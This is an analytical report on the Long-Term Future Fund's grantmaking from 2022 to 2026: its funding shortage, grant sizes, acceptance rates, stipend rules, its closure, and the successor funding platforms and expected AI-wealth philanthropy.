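This is a good reason not to assume that the shortage explains every attractive project that went unfunded. It is a much weaker objection to the November list, because Parikh and Zhang knew about any private concerns when they chose the examples. If they had rejected one of these applicants for faking data, their claim to donors that more money would have changed the decision would have been false. Zhang later advised that the fund would now narrowly accept such projects, which also makes little sense if the projects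 had hidden faults that ruled them out.

Milder concerns could still have played a part. Suppose that a project would have scored 3.2, but disappointing results from an earlier grant lower its score to 2.7. The fund would reject it with the bar at 2.9 but accept it with the bar at 2.5. The shortage and the earlier results both caused the refusal, since the fund would have paid for the project in early 2023, or if the earlier grant had gone better. Parikh and Zhang could honestly have described such a case as a refusal for lack of money, but a donor would have formed too high an opinion of the project if the description left out the earlier results.

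The objection is stronger against the late 2024 list. The fund said only that those projects were close to the bar, and that more money would pay for others of similar or slightly lower quality. It did not say that it had refused any particular project for lack of money. Because the fund described no weaknesses and gave no verdicts, a reader can't tell how much private information mattered.

Zhang thought the LTFF and other funders usually refused projects because the expected results did not seem to justify the cost, and that private problems did not explain most refusals. Zhang had chosen the examples partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm. In one of them, the caution was probably a mistake. While Zhang was looking into some mild warning signs, another funder supported the applicant, apparently without the same checks. As far as Zhang could later tell, none of the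 worries came true.

A commenter pointed out that how much an earlier refusal matters depends on how often funders reject projects because the applicant is bad, the proposal is bad, the project is a poor fit, or the money has run out. If funders rejected projects only because the money had run out, a refusal would not be evidence against the project. The commenter asked whether anyone knew the proportions, but nobody supplied them.

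### What became of the applicants

There is very little evidence about what happened to the people behind these near misses. Neither list includes a follow-up, and because the cases are fictional, outsiders can't check whether the applicants found other funding, worked unpaid or gave up.

The clearest evidence comes from a different group, the projects used as examples in the adverse-selection post. Zhang wrote that other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of them. If projects with known problems could find money elsewhere, some of the better ones the LTFF could not afford presumably did too. But Zhang was writing partly because those projects had found other donors, so they may have been unusually successful at finding them.

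Some applicants had other sources of funding. One anonymous biosecurity researcher asked for a year's stipend and secured most of the money elsewhere while the fund was considering the request. The LTFF then paid the remaining $17,000, and Zhang thought this might have been its best biosecurity grant of the year. A project like this one might have gone ahead without an LTFF grant, although the researcher would have had less to live on.

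The fund does not seem to have placed many refused projects with other funders. Its managers tried to refer applications, but the payout report for the eleven months to March 2024 mentions "at least 2" referrals. When the operator of an online marketplace for AI safety projects offered to take the fund's rejected applications, someone from the fund replied that it had little capacity for new work over the next few weeks and suggested asking again in a month.

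Refused applicants could apply again if their proposals had become substantially stronger. In the September session, a manager encouraged people who were still excited about their projects to continue in their own time or look for other funding, because the fund's decisions were difficult and it would often get them wrong. But the fund rarely gave feedback with a refusal, so an applicant who fell a tenth of a point short of the funding bar might not have known to tell the next funder how close they had come.

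## Grant numbers and grant sizes before and after the collapse

The Long-Term Future Fund cut its spending sharply after April 2023 by making fewer grants. The average grant size rose slightly.

| Period | Grants | Total | Grants a month | Spending a month | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3M | 3 | $108,000 | $38,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | 20 | $760,000 | $37,200 |
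| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36M | 13 | $488,000 | $38,000 |

The first row uses Bergal's figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, and the other two use the payout reports by Bergal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Between the second and third rows, the number of grants a month fell by 37% and spending fell by 36%. The average grant size had hardly changed since 2020, when the fund was about a seventh of its later size.

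The fund has given two different totals for its 2022 grants. In the September question-and-answer session, Zhang and colleagues reported about 250 grants worth $10 million, but the Long-Term Future Fund's August appeal gives $12 million. The $12 million figure would leave only about $160,000 for the first four months of 2023, when the fund was spending far more than that. The $10 million figure would leave about $2.2 million, close to the $2.5 million of grants that the public table lists for those months.

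### Splitting the first report at November 2022

The first payout report covers ten months before FTX collapsed and five months after, so its average mixes the two periods. The figures below are calculated separately for each period from the report's public table, which gives the month of each decision. They leave out November 2022 because FTX collapsed and the fund raised its bar for grants that month.

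| Decided | Grants | Average | Median | Average without grants above $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2022 | 164 | $41,600 | $20,000 | $34,000 |
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 78 | $34,900 | $15,650 | $32,400 |

The average grant fell by about $6,800, but about three-quarters of that fall comes from six grants of more than $200,000. Five came before the collapse and one after. The earlier five included the grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and MATS, and $234,121 to try out a London organisation that hoped to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. Without the six, the average fell by $1,600.

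Grants also vary so much in size that a difference of $6,800 could easily be due to chance. If we treat the grants in each group as random draws, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about $6,800. Grants of $100,000 or more made up 11% of the first group and 10% of the second.

The result depends somewhat on which months are included. The 62 grants from December to March averaged $35,000, with a median of $18,500, and none was above $200,000. That average is slightly higher than the earlier group's $34,000 without its largest grants. April lowered the later group's average because its grants, apart from one of $220,000, averaged only $22,000. November's 19 grants were also small, averaging $25,600. Adding them to the later group would widen the difference between the two groups' averages, excluding the largest grants, from $1,600 to about $3,000.

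The median grant fell from $20,000 to $15,650. This is better evidence that the typical grant became a little smaller, since a few huge grants can't cause the median to fall. But the fall could reflect shorter projects or grantees living in cheaper places, so it doesn't show that the fund was paying people less for the same work.

The number of public grants hardly changed, from 16.4 a month before the collapse to 15.6 after. This is a bit surprising, because Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the earlier grants. That would have left about 12 a month. The fund was receiving more applications by then, and enough of them evidently cleared the higher bar to make up most of the difference. The large fall came after April 2023, when the fund began to run short of cash.

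The table is incomplete, however. It lists 261 grants worth $10.03 million, which is 66 grants and $2.13 million less than the fund paid out. The fund left out 52 of the missing grants at the grantees' request. The report doesn't explain the other omissions or say when any of the 66 grants were made. If all 66 came before the collapse, the earlier average would drop to $38,900, and if all came after it, the later average would drop to $33,700. Neither would affect the comparison much. The monthly counts are less certain, because the missing grants could raise the earlier count to as many as 23 a month or the later one to nearly 29.

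The table also has smaller problems. It includes at least two grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid, and omits another, of $98,000, to Jeffrey Ladish for a new organisation to assess AI risks. It lists $138,000 for Solomon Sia's work on prediction markets, but Zhang's longer account of the grant gives $71,000. Using the lower figure would reduce the earlier average by about $400.

### Why the acceptance rate fell

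The share of applications that the fund accepted, counting desk rejections, fell from 37.4% in the first payout report to 19.3% in the second, though the first figure is hard to reconcile with the fund's other numbers.

In its August post on marginal grants, the Long-Term Future Fund reported that it had funded 263 (30%) of 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023. If the 327 grants in the payout report were 37.4% of applications, the fund received about 874 applications in sixteen months, slightly fewer than the 878 it reported for the shorter period. At Bergal's monthly averages, it would have received nearly 1,190 in the sixteen months. Parikh said in the September session that the fund had evaluated more than 1,000.

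The 37.4% figure may exclude applications that were withdrawn or still waiting for a decision, but the fund doesn't say. The 30% figure is probably a safer starting point, because the 878 applications behind it roughly match Bergal's monthly averages. From 30%, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 11 percentage points.

Growth in applications could explain at most three percentage points of the fall in the acceptance rate. The fund received about 75 applications a month between May 2023 and March 2024, compared with 68 to 73 in the earlier count, depending on whether that count covers twelve months or thirteen. If all the extra applications had been too weak to fund and the fund had still approved 20 to 22 projects a month, as before, it would have accepted 27% to 29%.

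The managers were also giving a larger share of applications a full evaluation. The rates in the two payout reports imply that desk rejections fell from about 25% of applications to 18.5%. Among the rest, the acceptance rate fell from 50% to 23.7%. If an increase in obviously weak applications had caused the drop in acceptance rates, the desk rejection rate should have risen. The 25% and 50% figures have the same unexplained denominator as the 37.4%, but only a very large error would reverse the pattern.

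The higher bar probably explains most of the remaining eight points. Parikh and Zhang thought that applications had improved, which would have raised the acceptance rate if the bar had stayed the same, so the bar's effect may have been larger than eight points. But the managers had also moved away from biosecurity, and some applicants may have given up during the long delays. The published rates don't distinguish these effects from the bar's.

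If the fund had kept accepting 30% of applications, it would have approved about 247 of the 825 it considered in those eleven months, instead of 159. The difference is 88 projects, or eight a month. At the 37.4% rate, the difference would be about 150 projects.

These figures measure the fall from an unusually generous period. The LTFF's acceptance rate had been low before. In 2020 it accepted 34 of 211 applications, or 16%, a lower rate than during the shortage. The fund was much smaller then and had a different pool of applicants, so the two rates don't show that it applied the same standard.

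### How the fund set stipends

Parikh explained how managers set grant amounts in an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues. Once a manager had decided that an applicant was worth funding, they commonly worked out the stipend in three steps:

1. Estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live.
2. Compare the applicant's request with 70% of that salary.
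3. If the two are close, pay what the applicant asked for. If not, consider changing it, taking account of things like their track record.

The fund's chair and the head of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. Managers were more likely to reduce a high request than to raise a low one, so low requests often led to small grants. In the second period, Robert Miles requested a $71,000 stipend for a year of making videos and doing other outreach. Zhang and colleagues describe this as substantially less than Miles could have earned elsewhere.

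Habryka wanted applicants to be able to apply the 70% rule themselves without much negotiation. He thought many of the best people would go into industry if stipends were too low, but that overly high stipends might attract people who wanted an easy income with little supervision.

Habryka also thought that self-employed people should generally receive 20% to 40% more, since they have to pay for health insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer would normally cover. This allowance can nearly cancel the discount. For example, someone who could earn $200,000 in industry would receive $140,000 at 70%, and the allowance would raise that to between $168,000 and $196,000. The recipient would still be worse off than in the industry job, because the extra money covers costs that an employee doesn't have.

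Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, approved in April 2023, was the only one above $200,000 in the later group. It paid for a year of full-time research, partly on shard theory and partly on the inner workings of systems trained with rewards. Shard theory is the idea that training gives an AI system many separate drives, each active in particular situations, instead of a single overall goal.

The fund had supported Turner before, with $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. Earlier in 2023 it had also given $115,411 to a team of five led by Turner, to cover stipends, travel and office space. The new grant of $220,000 was much larger than Turner's earlier individual grants, but it had to cover Turner's whole income for a year, whereas at least one of the earlier grants, the one from 2022, only topped up a research fellowship.

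Habryka listed the 30% discount and the self-employment allowance among the reasons for the amount, but didn't give the industry salary it was based on. If Habryka applied only the discount, that salary was about $314,000. If Habryka also added the allowance, it was between $224,000 and $262,000. Parikh wrote that some of the fund's grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, so none of these figures is implausible.

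The same money would have paid for about 14 grants of the median size in that period. Habryka rated Turner's work highly, so the grant wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it shows how much of a small fund's budget can depend on what a manager thinks a good researcher could earn elsewhere.

Stipends varied widely. In autumn 2022 the fund gave John Wentworth $180,000 for a year of alignment research, Garrett Baker $96,000 and Dan Valentine $25,000. The public table doesn't include reasons for the differences, which may reflect experience, location or the size of the request.

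One reader asked why the fund used industry pay as its benchmark instead of academic pay, which is usually lower. The reply was that part of professors' compensation is prestige and job security, which the LTFF couldn't offer. The managers disagreed about this too. In the September session, Zhang described their difficulty with graduate students, for whom the 70% rule would mean stipends far above the academic norm. Ignoring that norm would look odd and cost more. But many of these students didn't want to become professors and had gone to graduate school mainly because it was one of the few places with good technical mentors. Paying them the usual academic rate would also leave them much worse off than the fund's other grantees, even if their work was more valuable.

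In the account of the Turner grant, Habryka suggested that funders might have to cut stipends after FTX collapsed. Habryka added that if growing concern about AI did not bring in new donors, it might bring in more researchers and push wages down, which would also be good. The fund approved the $220,000 grant anyway.

### Fewer grants or smaller ones

Daniel Eth said in the comments on the August appeal that, with rare exceptions, extra money would go to more grants rather than larger grants for the same people. The payout reports fit this description. When money was short, the fund dropped projects from the bottom of its list instead of cutting every grant by the same percentage.

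A modest cut in pay would not have solved the problem. Reducing stipends from 70% of industry pay to 60% would have freed only a seventh of the budget, even if the fund had spent all its money on stipends. That would have paid for about 26 more grants in the eleven months to March 2024, less than a third of the 88 projects the fund would have added at its old 30% acceptance rate.

To approve all 88 with the $6.29 million that the managers recommended in that period, the fund would have had to cut the average approved grant by 36%, to about $25,500. A stipend worth 70% of industry pay would have fallen to 45%. This assumes that the extra projects cost as much as the others and that every expense could shrink equally. The second assumption is unlikely to hold, because a researcher can accept a lower stipend but can't buy the same computing time for 36% less.

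Small cuts to every grant may also do more damage than refusing a few projects. Suppose the fund has $100,000 and three applicants each ask for $50,000. A manager rates their projects at 10, 8 and 6 points. Funding the best two in full gets 18 points. Splitting the money equally gives each applicant about $33,000. If all three can do the full project for that amount, the fund gets 24 points. But if each does two-thirds of the work, the fund gets only 16, and the two strongest applicants are worse off. Some projects can't be done in part, because two-thirds of an experiment may produce no usable result.

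Parikh expected lower grants to push some people, who already lacked the benefits and security of ordinary employment, into higher-paid industry jobs. The strongest applicants may be the most likely to leave, since they tend to have the best alternatives.

Some donors and applicants still thought the fund should spread its money more widely. The donor who had suggested paying grants in instalments said that, if Parikh's 40% estimate was right, they would much rather support 14 researchers this way than pay 10 similar researchers in full upfront. A manager replied that project leaders would struggle to hire contractors on three-month grants, and that it might not be possible to fund a graduate student for part of a semester. These objections apply more to uncertain funding than to smaller grants, and a year's stipend at a lower rate would largely avoid them.

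A volunteer organiser who applied to other funders argued more directly for smaller grants. Good organisers often have several versions of a project ready for different budgets, the organiser said, so a fund could tell applicants that it liked their idea and ask what they could do with a third of the money. The organiser would much prefer 30% of a request to a rejection, and thought the negotiation would also help people plan a better project next time, while an outright refusal might drive them away. This argument is stronger for events or local groups, where volunteers can replace some paid work, than for a researcher whose main expense is rent.

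EA Funds replied that a decent fraction of applicants already gave several budgets and that it was comfortable adjusting the amounts. But it worried that applicants might feel unable to turn down a bad offer from a funder with so much power over them. The organiser was not persuaded, but acknowledged that negotiating would take up more of the managers' already scarce time.

Partial funding is easier when another funder pays the rest. In April 2023 the fund gave Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning and alignment, $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, paid the other half, so Kosoy did not have to take a pay cut.

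## From a lower bar to closure, 2024 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund's bar peaked around September 2023, and by June 2024 it was back to roughly its early 2023 level of 2.5. Zhang and colleagues report that the managers had raised it "a few times" because the fund was short of cash. It was 2.9 in August 2023, so the peak may have been somewhat higher. New donations and Open Philanthropy's match allowed the managers to lower it again.

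Zhang expected the bar to stay fairly steady for the next few months, then probably vary more than it had in 2022 and earlier. Zhang therefore hoped to find institutions and larger donors who could give the fund a longer runway.

### Stricter on interpretability

The lower bar did not fully apply to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its output by examining its internal parts. The managers had become stricter about funding it because other funders and employers now supported more of the work. But Zhang called the change "mild/moderate" and said many of the managers would still encourage people to enter the field.

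The LTFF had helped to attract these other funders and employers. It had paid independent researchers to study sparse autoencoders, and Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of them. It had also given Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their forum posts on "activation addition" into academic papers. This technique changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. The managers hoped that publication would expose the work to outside criticism and draw more machine learning researchers into alignment. (They also worried that better control over models would make them more commercially useful and speed up AI development, though Zhang guessed that the grant was the right call.)

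A short calculation shows why the presence of other funders should affect a decision. Suppose a project is worth V if somebody does it, and there is a chance q that someone else will pay for it if the LTFF refuses. The grant then adds only

(1 − q)V

If q rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the value of the grant falls from 0.8V to 0.5V, a drop of more than a third, although the project is the same. So a refusal can reflect a change in who else funds the work. Parikh had discounted the Conjecture workshop partly for the same reason.

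The weak point is q, which is hard to judge for a particular applicant. A manager can see that a field has more money and jobs than before, but the applicant may be unable to move to San Francisco or may want to study something that doesn't interest the new employers. If the manager overestimates the applicant's other options, a good project goes unfunded.

### The argument about gaps

In late 2024, around when the Long-Term Future Fund published its second list of borderline projects, Zhang argued publicly that the fund should continue because it filled gaps that other funders left. Zhang said that somebody needed to fund early-stage technical researchers outside the big AI companies, help people change careers, move quickly into new areas and back odd projects, and that nobody else did all of this at a reasonable scale. Zhang did not try to show that the fund's grants were more cost-effective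 than the alternatives.

Zhang also wanted a counterweight to the AI companies, which paid for a large share of technical safety work through their own safety teams. People hoping for a job at one of these companies may be slower to criticise it. Many of the other large funders had investments in AI companies or close social ties to their leaders.

Zhang saw limits in each of the alternatives. Open Philanthropy's technical grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars. Schmidt Futures' new programme on the science of AI safety excluded catastrophic risks. Programmes run by governments or AI companies were often short-lived and had high minimum grants. Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to support, could not guarantee that anybody with money would evaluate a given proposal.

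Zhang's survey left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and some European funders, which Zhang knew less about. The omission is serious because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported some of the same projects as the LTFF's parent organisation, including JJ Hepburn's AI Safety Support.

The argument is most convincing for very small grants. Joshua Clymer, who had worked on communications and on building the AI safety field, received $1,500 to rent computing power for a first technical project. Clymer wanted to know whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. Experts evaluated models trained on data from people who could not judge the models' performance properly. The models did not reliably follow instructions on hard tasks, even when they very probably had the necessary knowledge. A funder with a minimum grant of several hundred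 thousand dollars could not have made this grant.

The gap in support for newcomers was already closing, as courses such as BlueDot Impact's taught the basics of AI safety and MATS provided mentors. Zhang therefore expected the LTFF to make fewer grants to people just starting out, and more to those in mid-career or with some training. More than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund. One reader asked why the LTFF did not leave early-career grants mostly to Open Philanthropy, which had its own programme for them. So in 2025 the LTFF might have turned down a beginner who would have received a stipend in 2022, because a course or another funder seemed a better fit.

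Zhang estimated that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do these jobs. At about $100,000 a person, $1 million pays for ten years of one person's work. Split evenly, this could support roughly five to ten people in training and two to five independent researchers, with nothing left for new programmes or causes outside AI. Zhang thought this was arguably too little. The estimate is a minimum for keeping the fund useful and does not measure how many good projects lacked money. In the spring of 2023 the fund had spent $1 million every month.

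In a forum comment, Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in this area. But he said that when staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. This is evidence against a large stock of outstanding unfunded research. It is weaker evidence about the LTFF's applicants, because most of them wanted much smaller sums and many had never applied to Open Philanthropy.

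### Spending after March 2024

The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to EA Funds. The two payout reports covering January 2022 to March 2024 account for 468 of these grants and $17.5 million. The remaining grants, worth about $17.5 million, were therefore made either before 2022 or in the 28 months from April 2024 to July 2026.

This puts a limit on how much the fund can have spent in its last years. It granted $1.3 million in 2020 and about $923,000 in one round in early 2019. Even if it had spent nothing else before 2022, only $15.3 million would be left for the final 28 months, or about $545,000 a month. The true average must be lower, because the fund also ran other rounds in those early years. (If the $35 million leaves out grants that the fund kept private, the limit would be somewhat higher.)

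Spending probably never returned for long to the $1 million a month of spring 2023, even though the bar had come down. Parikh and Zhang calculated in 2023 that funding everything above a bar of 2.5 would cost about $830,000 a month. If the bar stayed near 2.5, then either fewer strong applications were coming in or the managers were evaluating them more slowly. Both are plausible, since other funders were funding some of the same people and the managers were increasingly busy with other work.

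### Why the managers closed the fund

On 11 August 2026 Parikh announced that the managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. Parikh gave a personal view of the reasons and warned that other managers might disagree with parts of it.

When Zhang joined in January 2022, people had already seriously discussed closing the LTFF and having another organisation take over its work, but many of the proposed replacements never appeared. By 2026, Parikh wrote, other grantmakers were running high-volume programmes in technical safety, career changes, policy and building up the field. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose projects together.

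Parikh thought that giving away billions of dollars well depended less on the hours available for evaluating applications than on people in AI safety noticing important considerations that others had underrated, and acting on them. This may be true of the field as a whole, but the applicants who waited months for an answer in 2023 had mainly needed evaluators to have more time. Parikh accepted that small grants in particular benefit from dedicated staff.

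The remaining reason was legal and reputational risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which by then housed EA Funds, bore that risk when the LTFF made an unusual grant. Most grants caused no difficulty, but many of those that most excited Parikh went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These took up disproportionate time. Parikh had gradually begun "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the Centre could manage.

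This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's case for the fund less than two years earlier, which relied partly on its willingness to back odd projects and accept more risk of bad publicity than most funders. The LTFF may still have been bolder than the others, but Parikh's account means some promising projects probably got less consideration for reasons unrelated to their quality or to how much money the fund had. A list of near misses would not include these projects, because more donations would not have changed the outcome.

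Parikh decided against passing the LTFF's name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would inherit a reputation it had not earned. A different name would let donors judge the new managers on their own grants.

### Dividing the remaining money

The managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mostly through the first funding round of Lightcone Commons. The rest would go to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day.

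The announcement did not state the balance, but EA Funds put the new fund's seed grant at about $1 million. If that was a quarter of the money, the LTFF had about $4 million left. Habryka expected the LTFF to put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, which is less than the other three-quarters, about $3 million. The managers may have kept some money for other grants, or the balance may have been closer to $3 million. The balance was probably between about $3 million and $4 million.

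On either estimate, the fund closed with at least three times the $993,000 it had in July 2023. Some of the money may already have been promised to grantees, as some was in July 2023, but nothing in Parikh's explanation suggests that the LTFF closed because it could not raise enough.

Sending money to Lightcone Commons created a conflict of interest because Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the head of the organisation that ran the platform. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual fees of 5% on the LTFF's contribution, or $100,000 on $2 million. The new platform still gained a well-known funder for its first round.

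### Lightcone Commons

The LTFF's pending applications also went to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had given permission. Applicants could then edit their proposals on the new platform. An application that might have just missed the LTFF's bar could now attract any of several funders, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, funders were expected to distribute about $20 million in the first round.

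Lightcone Commons has each evaluator rank projects in the order they would fund them, instead of averaging scores as the LTFF did. Each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. Funders can also choose projects directly. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

Suppose a project needs $80,000. A funder with a budget of $2 million would pay for all of it, while one with $6 million thinks it is worth only $40,000. They split the first $40,000 one to three, in proportion to their budgets, so the smaller funder pays $10,000 and the larger one $30,000. The smaller funder then covers the other $40,000 alone, so the project is fully funded.

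This helps projects that divide opinion, because anyone with a budget who supports a project can fund it. But it also means nobody can block a grant they believe is harmful.

Lightcone Commons gives evaluators mixed incentives to fund small projects. It pays them 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, so an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, whether the $1 million goes to one organisation or to 29 people at the LTFF's old average of $34,600. The 29 small grants take far more work. Evaluators can also ignore applications outside their expertise, so a small proposal may never get a full evaluation, which was Zhang's complaint about Manifund. But Habryka thinks many of the most effective grants are small, and evaluators can choose to look for them.

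In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) planned to use the platform to make "micro-grants" from a fund for corrigibility research.

Applicants may have to wait longer than they did at the LTFF, where the average wait in 2023 was about two months. The first round took applications until 22 August 2026, with decisions due around 22 October, and Lightcone Commons had announced the results by November. Later rounds follow every three months, so someone who missed the August deadline by a day would wait five months for an answer instead of two. But applicants know the dates in advance, as Hepburn had wanted.

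Habryka's solution for urgent cases is to let funders give trusted people a budget they can spend immediately. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the project also wins funding in the next round, the first $10,000 of that funding refills the person's budget. Habryka hoped that in later rounds most successful applicants would receive at least part of their money within two weeks.

### The Transformative AI Fund

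The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the old LTFF. Anyone can apply at any time, and the fund expects most grants to be below $150,000 and hardly any to exceed $300,000. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time. Its scope is narrower than the LTFF's. It supports work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where they overlap with AI, so the Australian nuclear war study on the November 2023 list would not qualify.

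EA Funds warned that decisions would be slower during the first few months and did not promise a response time. It said it would publish figures in quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. This caution makes sense given that the LTFF missed its eight-week deadline, but it gives applicants who need money soon little to plan around.

The $1 million seed grant would pay for about 26 grants of the size the LTFF was making in 2023–24, or roughly two months of its grantmaking at that pace. Zhang had considered $1 million a year arguably too small for the LTFF's work. EA Funds said that the field could use several times more and asked for donations.

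In 2023, the LTFF had told donors that good projects were waiting for money. In the new appeal, EA Funds instead expected a great deal of money to arrive and worried that too few organisations would be able to use it. Large donors mostly give to established organisations, which often begin with a small first grant. A reliable early $25,000 might persuade somebody to leave a safe job and try to start an organisation. Like the LTFF, EA Funds justified such grants as hits-based giving.

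EA Funds also argued for spending before the new money arrives, because organisations take time to build. It pointed to Coefficient Giving, which had raised its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected other donors to give more later. But Coefficient Giving warned that this future funding was "far from guaranteed".

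### The money expected in 2026

The expected sums are very large by the LTFF's standards. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covered all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Anthropic did so on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion, more than 2,000 times everything the LTFF ever granted. But the donors still have to decide when to give and to whom, and one commenter on the EA Forum noted that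 the founders' pledges are not legally binding.

Little AI safety funding comes in amounts that suit the LTFF's typical applicant. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. That grant is larger than the LTFF's lifetime total. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* lists more than $50 million directed in 2025 and more than 50 projects supported, which suggests about $1 million per project. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

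Smaller sums are available, but often with restrictions. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the AI company's model-training service. Credits would have been ideal for Clymer's experiment, but they can't cover living expenses. Harms awarded $75,000 in prizes over two rounds to about two dozen researchers, an average of roughly $3,000 each. The prizes were for finished work, so they don't help someone who needs an income while starting out.

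An early-stage applicant in late 2026 therefore has more places to apply than in 2023, but the best evidence of large new funding is for grants to organisations. How much individuals benefit will depend heavily on whether big donors give part of their money to people willing to make small grants, as happened in 2022, when the Future Fund's regrantors recommended many of them.

In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspected that a similar period of "freewheeling regranting" might be returning and asked how Lightcone Commons could do better. People on Lightcone Commons who can spend their budgets immediately have much the same role as the Future Fund's regrantors. They can reach small projects that a large foundation would never see, but they may also approve weak ones quickly.

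The new money also depends on how well a few companies do, as the Future Fund's did. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether a crash might matter less than it seemed, because money for AI safety could be worth much less if one happened.

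Chen, who had received LTFF money in 2022 to build Manifold Markets, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI as well. If so, having several funders on one platform protects applicants less than it appears to, because one fall in share prices could make them all cut back. A large organisation with a multi-year grant might get by on its reserves, but a researcher on a six-month stipend would need a new funder almost immediately.
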